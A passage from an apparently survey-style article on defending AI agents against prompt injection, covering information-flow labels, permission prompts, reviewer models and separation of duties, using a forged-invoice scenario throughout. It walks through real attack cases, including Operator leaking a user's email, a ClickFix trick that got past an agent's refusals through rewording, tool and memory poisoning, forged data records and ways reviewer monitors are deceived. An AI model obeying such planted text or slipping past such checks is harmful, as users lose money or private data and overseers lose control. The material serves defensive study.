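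- A cast assigns a label to data from a tool whose developers supplied none, within a limit set in advance.

The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The copy returns only a value of an approved form, and the original agent's context keeps its label. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulated copy can still return a false value of the approved form, such as the attacker's account number. In their tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA's protections, and agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks. The researchers claim only that somebody authorised each exception and that the system logged it, a weaker guarantee than noninterference.

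### Planning around labels

A planner that doesn't know the policy may open a variable unnecessarily and then need approval for every later action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a variable, the planner is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.

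The planner can also ask the user to endorse a variable's contents. Suppose a user asks the agent to complete a ten-item to-do list from an email, and each item requires a consequential action. The user has to approve ten calls if the planner opens the email without endorsement, but only one approval is needed if the user endorses the email first. That approval also covers anything an attacker has added to the list, so a mistake has larger consequences. PRUDENTIA doesn't offer general declassification, because Kolluri and colleagues think whether to release private data depends on the situation and users should judge each call.

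The researchers counted the approvals an agent needed for the tasks it completed in AgentDojo without attacks. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over the whole benchmark. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With the related o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

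With o3-mini and nobody available to give approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and the agent that always asked 24.3%. These results support using labels to decide when to interrupt the user. The experiment assumed that users would approve legitimate calls and reject malicious ones, so it didn't test how well they would respond.

PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, without needing any approvals. The user's only tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, so the planner never had to open the hidden text.

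### What should carry a label

A developer also has to decide how much data each label covers. A single label for a whole search result is simple, but one untrusted subject line then makes the whole result untrusted. FIDES labels individual fields where it can, so the planner can use an email's date without reading its body. In the WASP tests, PRUDENTIA marked a page's buttons as trusted and the text of users' posts as untrusted, which let the planner operate the page without reading the posts.

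Labeling smaller units reduces unnecessary restrictions but requires more work, and a model's context has no natural boundaries smaller than a message or field. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing divisions, such as the website that a passage came from. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels whole records, each with a list of people who may receive it. A summary of two records can go only to people on both lists.

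Labels can also follow data outside the model. *AgentLoupe* (2026) labels running programs, files and network connections. If a labelled program writes a file and another program opens it, the second program receives the label. To keep labels from spreading everywhere, AgentLoupe starts a new chain with each independent prompt. It records actions but doesn't block them, so a missing link in a chain would make an investigation harder but wouldn't affect whether a payment goes through.

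### Leaks that labels miss

An agent can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose it writes to an outside bookkeeper only when the user's bank balance is too low to pay an invoice. Even if the message contains only "please call", the bookkeeper can infer from receiving it that the balance is low. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover this kind of leak.

SPA addresses this by giving each step of a plan the label of the conditions that led to it. The message to the bookkeeper would inherit the confidentiality of the bank balance, so the policy could block it. The same method handles untrusted conditions, so an attacker's email can't trigger a sensitive action just by determining which branch of the plan runs. The drawback is that more steps get restrictive labels.

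A monitor can also miss a leak if it checks only the agent's current label. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it out in a single call. The monitor would allow this call because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA works out the label the call would produce and checks that label before the tool runs.

Other channels are harder to label. An observer might learn something from how long the agent takes to answer or from the size of its network messages, and FIDES and APPA both exclude timing from their guarantees. Refusals can also leak information, as in CaMeL. The checker in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* therefore returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED", without a reason, but even that reveals one bit to anyone who can see it.

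## Separation of privilege: requiring a second, independent approval

Labels can show that an account number came from an email, but for a new supplier, an email may be the mail assistant's only source for one. A rule that refuses all such payments would also refuse genuine ones, so someone must be able to approve exceptions. Separation of privilege gives that approval to a second party, so an attacker who fools only the assistant can't move the money. This protection is weaker if the same email can also fool the second party.

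### What a second key is worth

Suppose two parties must approve every payment, and each wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both approve a bad payment in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, or 0.25%. If they always err on the same payments, both approve 5%, and the second approval has added nothing. For an error rate p and a correlation ρ between the two parties' errors, the probability that both approve is

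p² + ρp(1 − p).

When p is 5%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the result from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 2.6%.

Two approvers are most likely to make the same error when they rely on the same information. If two bookkeepers in different offices check an account number against the same forged email, the forgery deceives both. An attacker who can revise the email will also look for wording that deceives both, so their errors may be more correlated under attack than when they make ordinary mistakes.

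A second key also blocks more legitimate payments. If each party wrongly refuses 5% of them, again independently, 9.75% fail.

### How people respond to permission prompts

The user is the obvious person to give the second approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of this programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, including matters of taste, but the gap still suggests that they read plans more closely.

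Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer. Even so, the decline fits approval fatigue, where people who have approved many requests stop paying attention to new ones.

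A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

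Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request because of the agent's own error, not an attack. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on a reviewing model. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

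The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than approving every action did, and 14.5 points less than the reviewing model did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group. These participants had fewer prompts to read but still approved more of the overreaching actions, though Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

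### Misleading the agent, the user or both

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies eleven attacks. Two of them involve what it calls the "human weak link", and they show different ways an approval can fail.

The first was on OpenAI's Operator. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes instructions for Operator to get the user's confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a message, but not before intermediate steps. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, noticed that typing text rarely triggered a confirmation. *ChatGPT Operator*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he built a web page that sent text to his server as Operator typed it, with no button to press. He then planted an issue on GitHub that presented the page as a tool for combining pieces of text. Operator followed the link, opened the user's account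 settings on Hacker News, copied the private email address and typed it into Rehberger's page.

The user had no chance to refuse, because the system treated typing as an intermediate step. In other tests the system asked for confirmation, but mostly with generic warnings that a website might contain conflicting instructions. These didn't identify the suspicious text or what it had made the agent do. Asking at every step is not a good remedy either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that confirming every page visit would shift the burden of judging to users who may not have the expertise or patience for it.

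The second attack adapts ClickFix, a trick criminals use against people. A web page claims that something is broken or that visitors must prove they are human. When a visitor clicks a button, the page copies a malicious command to the clipboard, then tells the visitor to paste it into a terminal and run it. ClickFix attacks tied to phishing emails grew fourfold between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks*. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) describes sponsored search results that led people to shared Claude chats disguised as official installation guides. These victims had full authority over their computers and used it to run the attacker's command themselves.

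In Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, Rehberger tried the same trick on a computer-using agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The agent clicked the button, opened a terminal and pasted the command. It sometimes refused at first, but almost never did after he changed "Are you a Human?" to "Are you a Computer?" and gave the button a more innocent label.

This demonstration misled only the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests requiring the user's consent before an agent copies anything from a browser into a terminal. That would help if the user recognised the command as dangerous. But a user who checked the web page to see why the agent needed the command would read much the same story that already deceives people, so the page could mislead both the agent and the user.

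### What the prompt for the invoice should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step and to their own instruction.

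The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four prompt designs and had them each judge 12 requests, half of them harmful. The chronological log and the linked summary contained the same facts, but the summary combined them into a statement of what the action would do.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
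| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and a log of all steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, in a linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further benefit of the summary is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 with each design. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, probably far more than users encounter in practice, so people may be less alert outside the experiment.

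Hossain and colleagues built the summary on four principles. The prompt should repeat the user's original instruction word for word. It should show the exact action from the monitor's record, not the agent's description of it. It should state the combined effect of that action and the steps before it. Finally, users should be able to open the evidence for each claim, and the prompt should show missing evidence as missing. For the invoice, that could look like this:

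```
You asked:       "Find the invoice from the paper supplier and pay it"
Payment:         480.00 EUR to account 5521 4417
Account source:  email received today  [open]
Saved account:   8034 9032 (different)
Not confirmed:   that 5521 4417 belongs to the paper supplier
```

Ordinary code should fill in these lines from the monitor's log and the bank's list of payees, because the agent's summary might repeat the attacker's false claim about a change of bank. A prompt this detailed takes longer to read, so it suits rare actions, such as payments to new accounts, better than frequent ones, such as opening a file.

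If the user has paid the supplier before, the mismatch between the saved account and the one in the email is a good reason to stop. A new supplier has no saved account, so the account information on the screen comes only from the email. The user's approval is then independent only if they check the account number somewhere else, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number from a signed contract. Calling a phone number in the same email could connect them to the attacker.

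### A second model that reads the same email

A model can review every action without getting tired. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and nobody had written text to deceive the reviewer.

If a reviewing model receives the agent's whole context, including the planted email, the note about the supplier's new bank gives the reviewer the same false reason to approve the payment. The attacker can also add a sentence for the reviewer, such as a claim that the accounts department has verified the number. Different instructions may make the reviewer more suspicious, but its evidence still comes from the attacker.

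An attack can get past both a model and its reviewer. In the adaptive tests described earlier, planted text got past both a separate detector and Gemini 2.5 Pro in most scenarios. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers optimised one part of an attack against the model and another against its guard, and the combination defeated both.

In a July 2026 comparison, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had hired, ran 72 scenarios with planted text ten times each. On GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of roughly 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the result. Against three Claude models, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's reviewer and none succeeded with it, so we can learn little from this test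 about what that reviewer adds.

### Reviewers that receive only the request and the action

The reviewer in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so the planted email never reaches it. The software also removes the agent's own prose, because a manipulated agent could pass on a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action. In Anthropic's example, a file tells the agent to send secret keys to a web address "for validation". The reviewer doesn't receive that explanation and only has to judge whether the user wanted the keys sent there.

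Anthropic also found that adding the tool results and the agent's prose made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The first version of the reviewer Anthropic described wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went too far while trying to help. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who wants a proposed code change "cleaned up" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting its history. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 12% of these at first,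 and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it protects.

The design works only if the software can identify which messages came from the user. Delegation between agents can obscure a message's origin, as in the boundary laundering described earlier, so Claude Code also reviews each delegation while it can still compare the task with what the user typed.

For the invoice, a reviewer of this kind receives the request "find the invoice from the paper supplier and pay it" and a call to transfer 480 euros to some account. The call looks equally reasonable whether the account number came from the supplier or the attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular item, the reviewer can't determine where the agent got it. A strict reviewer could reject any account the user hadn't named, but it would then reject the genuine invoice too. Information-flow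 labels could provide the missing source. If the monitor added a fixed field such as "account source: email, not a saved payee", the reviewer could tell where the account number came from without reading anything the attacker wrote.

A person and a model could also hold one key each. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers and a model reviewer judged the same commands, so we can roughly check whether their errors were independent. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6, so the commands the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people too. Together, the testers and the reviewer missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the reviewer alone. The testers approved so many dangerous commands that even complete independence would have reduced the combined rate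 only to about 9.5%, so a second key has to be reasonably reliable as well as independent.

### Separate roles and single-use approvals

Adding more models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. Another 59 cases disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way. Based on the majority of each model's five answers, the three models permitted 53, 56 and 59 of these. Even if all three had to approve a command before it ran, at least 50 of the 59 would have got through. These figures count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming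 that the agent approves its own requests, so a person might have stopped some of them.

The models' five answers to the same case also agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness. Asking the same model twice is therefore a poor substitute for a second, independent approval. An agent that can keep resubmitting a refused action may also eventually get a different answer. Claude Code limits such retries by handing control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

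Jing instead has ordinary code give the second approval. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, in which case no reply counts as refusal. An executor then runs only approved actions. An auditor reviews the log of decisions on a schedule, so it can reveal a bad payment but not prevent it. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. Unlike designs that separate the model that reads from the model that acts, this one lets the planner read anything but doesn't let it approve its own proposals.

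An approval covers only the exact bytes that the gate examined, and it works once. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. In an early version, an attacker could get a script approved and then change it, and two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. The executor now computes a digest, a short value derived from the script's contents, and compares it with the approved one. With this check, none of the seven scripts ran. Making approvals single-use raised the share of replay attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

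On 117 disguised commands, the attack success rate was 98.3% when the agent ran commands directly. It fell to 43.6% with a gate that checked the text of each command and to 30.8% with the full set of roles. Adding an operating-system sandbox, which restricts where programs can write, reduced it to 7.7%. The sandbox provided much of the protection because it blocked file operations that the gate's rules had failed to recognise.

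The complete system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), but the gate itself refused none of them. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate permitted and those the sandbox allowed the agent to change. Aligning the two might therefore let the system complete some of the refused tasks without weakening the approval rule.

The 7.7% figure warrants some caution because it comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 took effect, a similar rate, but the simulation hadn't predicted any of those five. One independent researcher designed the system and the benchmark and ran everything on a single Windows computer, so results may differ on other systems.

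The study didn't measure how well people decide the cases the gate refers to them. Its main results count every referral as an approval, which is the safer assumption if an agent can answer its own requests. Jing also cites a warning that agents can get around separation of duties by routing approvals through one another.

For the invoice, binding the approval to exact values would stop the agent from changing the account number after the user had approved the payment, but it wouldn't help if the approved number was already the attacker's.

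## Attacks that succeed with every check in place

Even if all the mechanisms in the previous sections work as intended, an attacker can still lie about the facts on which a permitted action depends. The mechanisms prevent the attacker from adding a step to the agent's plan, getting around the monitor or changing a value after the user has approved it.

### A forged invoice

The user has ordered paper from a supplier they have never paid before. An attacker learns of the order and sends an invoice in the supplier's name before the genuine one arrives. It is for 480 euros, the price the user expects, but gives the attacker's account number. It contains only what an ordinary invoice would, with no note to an AI assistant.

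The privileged model writes its plan before the agent opens any mail: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, get the user's approval and make one transfer. The quarantined model extracts both values correctly. The amount is a valid sum in euros, and the account number has the right length and check digits. The policy allows one transfer of up to 500 euros to a new payee if the user approves it. The account number is labeled as coming from an email, so the monitor asks for the user's approval. The prompt includes a notice that the bank has no saved account for this supplier, which is true of every new supplier, so the user approves. The monitor sends the bank the values the user saw, and the bank pays the attacker.

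The checks did limit the damage to one payment of 480 euros, and the attacker did not get the rest of the balance or the contents of the mailbox. A careful human assistant could easily have made the same payment, because forged invoices also fool people unless somebody confirms the account number with the supplier through another channel.

Whether this counts as prompt injection depends on the definition. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If a source lies about something it is entitled to decide, the paper classifies the lie as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. Under this definition, a stranger who specifies where to pay the supplier is attacking the agent, while a real supplier that overstates its own bill is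 supplying misinformation. A system can act on the difference only if it can tell the two senders apart, which is hard when the supplier is new.

### False facts in an action the user requested

Some lies are easier to catch because the agent has access to a record that contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues, working at Amazon, built 90 such cases. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives a false figure of $1,074.99. The agent would issue a refund anyway, so the attacker only has to change the amount.

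The researchers varied the reason the planted text gave for the higher figure. Some texts contained only a direct request. Others used an invented rule ("policy requires adding the repair cost"), an invented consequence, an invented limit on what the system could process, an invented special meaning for the displayed amount, or a false fact. Averaged over five models with no defence, direct requests succeeded 15.0% of the time, invented rules 21.2% and false facts 18.6%. Only the gap between invented rules and direct requests was clearly larger than the variation between cases.

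DRIFT's isolator uses a model to look for instructions in tool results and delete suspicious text. It reduced the success rate of direct requests to 2.4%, but false facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Progent's tool policies barely helped, because the attacker used a tool that the task needed and the correct amount was not known when the task began. In a sample of runs with two of the models, Progent blocked 8 of the 116 calls that contained the attacker's values.

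In one case, a buyer complained that a used camera took 8 pictures a second instead of the 20 in the listing. When the seller's evidence included an order to deny the refund, none of the five models complied. When it included an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre that found no defect, three of the five denied the refund. Under the platform's rules, the buyer's measurements should have outweighed the seller's tests from before shipping. The report's dates were also impossible. According to the report, the seller sent the camera for testing after the dispute began, but the test was complete on 22 January, two days before the buyer opened the dispute.

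A careful human assistant would probably have noticed the dates, or at least followed the rule. In most of these cases the user's request identifies the record that settles the question, so a person who followed it would not be fooled. Models can also do better. When the researchers' standing instructions told the agent which sources took priority, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 17.0% to 8.9%. Zhang and colleagues caution that this may overstate how well the method works elsewhere, because the instructions followed the same principles as the benchmark's own cases.

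The user's request can also leave the agent with no such record. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) tested CaMeL on a scenario in which a homeowner asks an agent to let their daughter in and says that her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the front door. An attacker who can supply the ID gets the door opened without changing the plan. A human assistant would probably want to know who left the message.

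### Sources that the system wrongly trusts

The privileged model in a split design has to read tool descriptions, because it can't plan without knowing what the tools do. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore define an agent's control flow as intact if it follows a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. But attackers can put malicious instructions in tool names and descriptions, which Kim and colleagues call tool poisoning. For example, an attacker could write in an accounting add-on's description that the bank's list of payees is out of date and that agents should look up accounts with the add-on instead. The privileged model could then write a plan that pays whatever account the add-on returns, and the agent's control flow would still be intact by that definition. If an administrator has marked the add-on's results as trusted, the payment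 would also pass the label check.

Stored memory raises a similar problem. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes an attacker who has no permission to write to the agent's memory but plants content there through a normal interaction, and the agent retrieves it later. The attack on ChatGPT's macOS app worked much like this. This route is easier than the one implied by Kim and colleagues, who class memory poisoning as an attack by someone with access to the agent's internals. A careful person might also rely on their own earlier note, but would be more likely than an agent to remember that the information came from a stranger's email.

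An attacker can also disguise text as data that the system itself produced. A mail tool typically returns each message as a record with separate fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, but the stranger who wrote the message controls the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote punctuation into the body that seemed to end one record and begin another with a forged sender. An ordinary program would still read this as part of the body, because the tool marks the attacker's quotation marks as plain text, but language models often treat the forged record as real. In tests on six models, this kind of attack succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for tool results. It worked on GPT-5.2 almost as often even when the punctuation was wrong, with dollar signs in place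 of quotation marks.

In the invoice case, the attacker could send an email from their own address with text in the body that looks like a second email from the supplier. A person using a normal mail program would see one email from a stranger. The trick works on models because they receive the email's fields and their contents as one stream of text.

Choi and colleagues also tried the method on three programming agents: Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a stranger's comment on GitHub appeared to come from a project's maintainer and contained a command presented as a fix. The agents asked for approval before running the command, but stated in their displayed reasoning that the maintainer had recommended it. A user who relied on that explanation, without opening the comment on GitHub and seeing its real author, would probably approve.

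The researchers then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the disguised data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Fixing the plan in advance reduced the disguised data's success rate to 40.7%, and splitting the agent into two models, without rules about data, reduced it to 25.0%. Another defence, which added a random code to each field name so that an attacker could not imitate it, reduced the rate to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against this defence added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a total.

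### Summaries that change the user's decision

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant which of two paper suppliers offers better terms, and one supplier's quote contains a paragraph written to look like an independent review. The assistant recommends that supplier, and the user places the order. The assistant has only read mail and written an answer, so the monitor has no harmful tool call to refuse. A label could mark the answer as untrusted, but every summary of a stranger's email would get the same label.

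Pai's experiments with slanted professional documents are the closest test of this. With no defence, the planted text changed the agent's conclusion in 27% to 33% of trials on financial documents, depending on the model. Pai classified the answers in 91 of 141 successful attacks as having the same structure as a legitimate conclusion, which leaves an output filter little to detect. The documents were synthetic, each figure for financial documents comes from 30 trials, and another model judged the results.

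An agent can also do harm through the text it sends. In 38 of Zhang and colleagues' 90 cases, the attacker wanted the agent to include harmful content, such as a false claim or confidential information, in an email, comment or other free text. Tool policies can limit who receives a message but generally don't constrain its content.

In the earlier example, planted analysis led an agent to rate a fund's risk as low instead of medium-high. A careful human analyst would have had a good chance of avoiding this mistake, because the same document described concentrated investments and unhedged risks. People are less likely to catch such an error when all their information comes from the attacker. A user who reads only the agent's summary is in that position, even if the original document contained evidence against the low rating.

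### Permissions that allow more than their author meant

A correctly enforced policy can still be too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an example from OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which involved no outside attacker. Agents in separate sandboxes had access to a shared service for downloading software packages. Whoever granted the access presumably meant it only for downloads, but the service also made other internet requests for the agents and let them leave data for one another. A human contractor would probably have understood the purpose of the access without a written rule.

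A series of individually acceptable steps can also cause harm. In an example from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), a user asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate, and the report includes sensitive data. The user wanted the agent to read the files, write the report and send it, but a careful colleague would have removed any passwords first. The paper proposes labels to block such calls, but this works only if someone has identified the sensitive data and the permitted recipients.

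The same paper proposes that an agent's decisions should depend only on the parts of untrusted data that are relevant to the task. This rule would exclude a planted request to forward the mailbox, but it would allow the account number on a forged invoice, because that number is relevant to paying the invoice.

The invoice policy limits each task to one transfer of up to 500 euros but sets no limit across tasks. An attacker who sends a forged invoice for 480 euros every month could collect 5,760 euros in a year without exceeding the limit. A human bookkeeper might notice the repeated invoices. A yearly limit for each payee would help, but the policy's author would have to foresee the need for one.

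### Tasks whose instructions are in the data

Users often ask an agent to "do what this email asks" or "follow the setup guide", so the instructions they want carried out are in text that somebody else wrote. A design that never lets such text choose an action protects the user from planted instructions but can't do the task. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES.

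Smaller versions of the problem are common. *AgentDyn* (2026) gives the example of a checkout page that displays "Please log in first". The agent should comply, even though the user never mentioned logging in. The GitLab agent that has to read a second issue to summarise the first is another example. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish helpful adjustments like these from injections by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task.

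Browsers face a similar problem with the extra code that web pages load, because blocking all of it would break many pages. The table lists four browser protections and their rough equivalents for an agent that has to follow a setup guide.

| Browser protection | What it does | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content Security Policy | Lets a site specify which scripts may load | Follow instructions only from the software maker's own site |
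| Same-origin policy | Keeps one site's code from reading another site's data | Let the guide affect only the software it describes |
| Sandboxed frames | Isolate embedded content from the rest of the page | Follow the guide on a test machine with no passwords or bank access |
| Subresource Integrity | Rejects a script that has changed since the developer approved it | Reject a guide that has changed since somebody reviewed it |

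These protections are partial even in browsers, since a script from an approved source can still be malicious. They also depend on knowing where code came from and confining it, which agents can't reliably do with instructions. And a website's owner chooses in advance which scripts the page will load, whereas an agent's user may ask it to find a guide that neither of them has seen.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a better rule would first have to identify new instructions in the data and then decide whether the agent should follow each one. Traditional systems have rules for the second step, but the paper finds no equivalent for agents.

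A careful human assistant told to "do what this email asks" carries out the ordinary requests and checks with the user about a strange one, such as a request for the company's bank login. People are less reliable with setup guides, because they often can't judge what a command does. Fake installation guides have exploited this to get people to run malicious commands.

### What the strict designs cannot complete

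Two of these studies tested Progent and CaMeL on harmless tasks as well as attacks. The figures from Zhang and colleagues are averages over five models, and those from Choi and colleagues are for GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Zhang: attacks succeed | Zhang: harmless tasks completed | Choi: attacks succeed | Choi: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 22.2% | 81.4% |
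| CaMeL with data-flow rules | 1.3% | 13.3% | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL therefore failed to complete about 87% of the harmless tasks in one study and 64% in the other, compared with 5% and 14% for agents with no defence. This partly explains its low attack success rates, because an agent that stops early can't make the wrong payment. The failure rates also depend on the rules the researchers chose. Zhang and colleagues required values such as amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, but their tasks often depended on values the agent had to find along the way. Choi and colleagues used CaMeL's strictest mode, which also tracks indirect influences on a value. In the normal mode, 23.1% of attacks succeeded, which they traced to a software error that dropped the "untrusted" label from extracted values.

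### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks would not reveal these problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing tests mainly use planted instructions that redirect the agent to a new task, the kind of attack that fixed plans and tool policies stop best. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes all of AgentDojo's attack goals as actions. A few are not, such as making the agent recommend a certain hotel, but the FIDES researchers left attacks of that kind out of their results. Slanted summaries therefore barely affect the best-known scores.

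Benchmarks also rarely include helpful instructions from third parties. As *AgentDyn* points out, a defence can then look secure by making the agent stick to its first plan, and the benchmark won't measure how many helpful instructions the agent would ignore.

The newer tests also have gaps. Every run in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark starts from a fresh copy of the environment, so it doesn't cover an attacker who plants a false note in one task and profits from it in the next, or who collects small payments over several months. The benchmark also includes only cases where the user's request settles the disputed decision or identifies a record or procedure that does. This makes the results easier to score, but it excludes the forged invoice from a new supplier, where the agent has no such record to consult.

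## How shipped products and official guidance apply the principles

CaMeL failed most harmless tasks under strict data-flow rules, and a company could hardly sell an agent that did the same. Chrome's browsing agent, Claude Code and ChatGPT instead combine several less restrictive mechanisms. Some are deterministic code, and others depend on a model's judgement. The table lists the main ones and the principle each mostly implements.

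| Product | Mechanism | Principle | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Page scanner | Input validation | A model |
| Chrome | Limits on which sites the agent can use | Least privilege | A model picks the sites, and the browser enforces the limits |
| Chrome | Reviewer for each action | Separation of privilege | A model |
| Chrome | Confirmation prompts | Separation of privilege | The user, after a fixed list or a model triggers the prompt |
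| Claude Code | Permission rules | Complete mediation | Fixed code |
| Claude Code | Sandbox | Least privilege | The operating system |
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Separation of privilege | A model |
| ChatGPT | Link check | Complete mediation | Fixed code, then sometimes the user |
| ChatGPT | Lockdown Mode | Least privilege | Fixed code |

### Chrome: a reviewer that doesn't read the page

Google's Chrome browser includes an agent, built on the Gemini model, that clicks and types on websites where the user may already be logged in. Its planner, the model that chooses each action, reads web pages. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says this makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Google uses spotlighting, trains Gemini on known attacks, and runs a classifier on every page to detect planted instructions. The remaining mechanisms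 are for cases where these defenses fail.

The User Alignment Critic is a second Gemini model that reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it either approves or vetoes the action. After a veto, the planner gets feedback and tries again. If the planner keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

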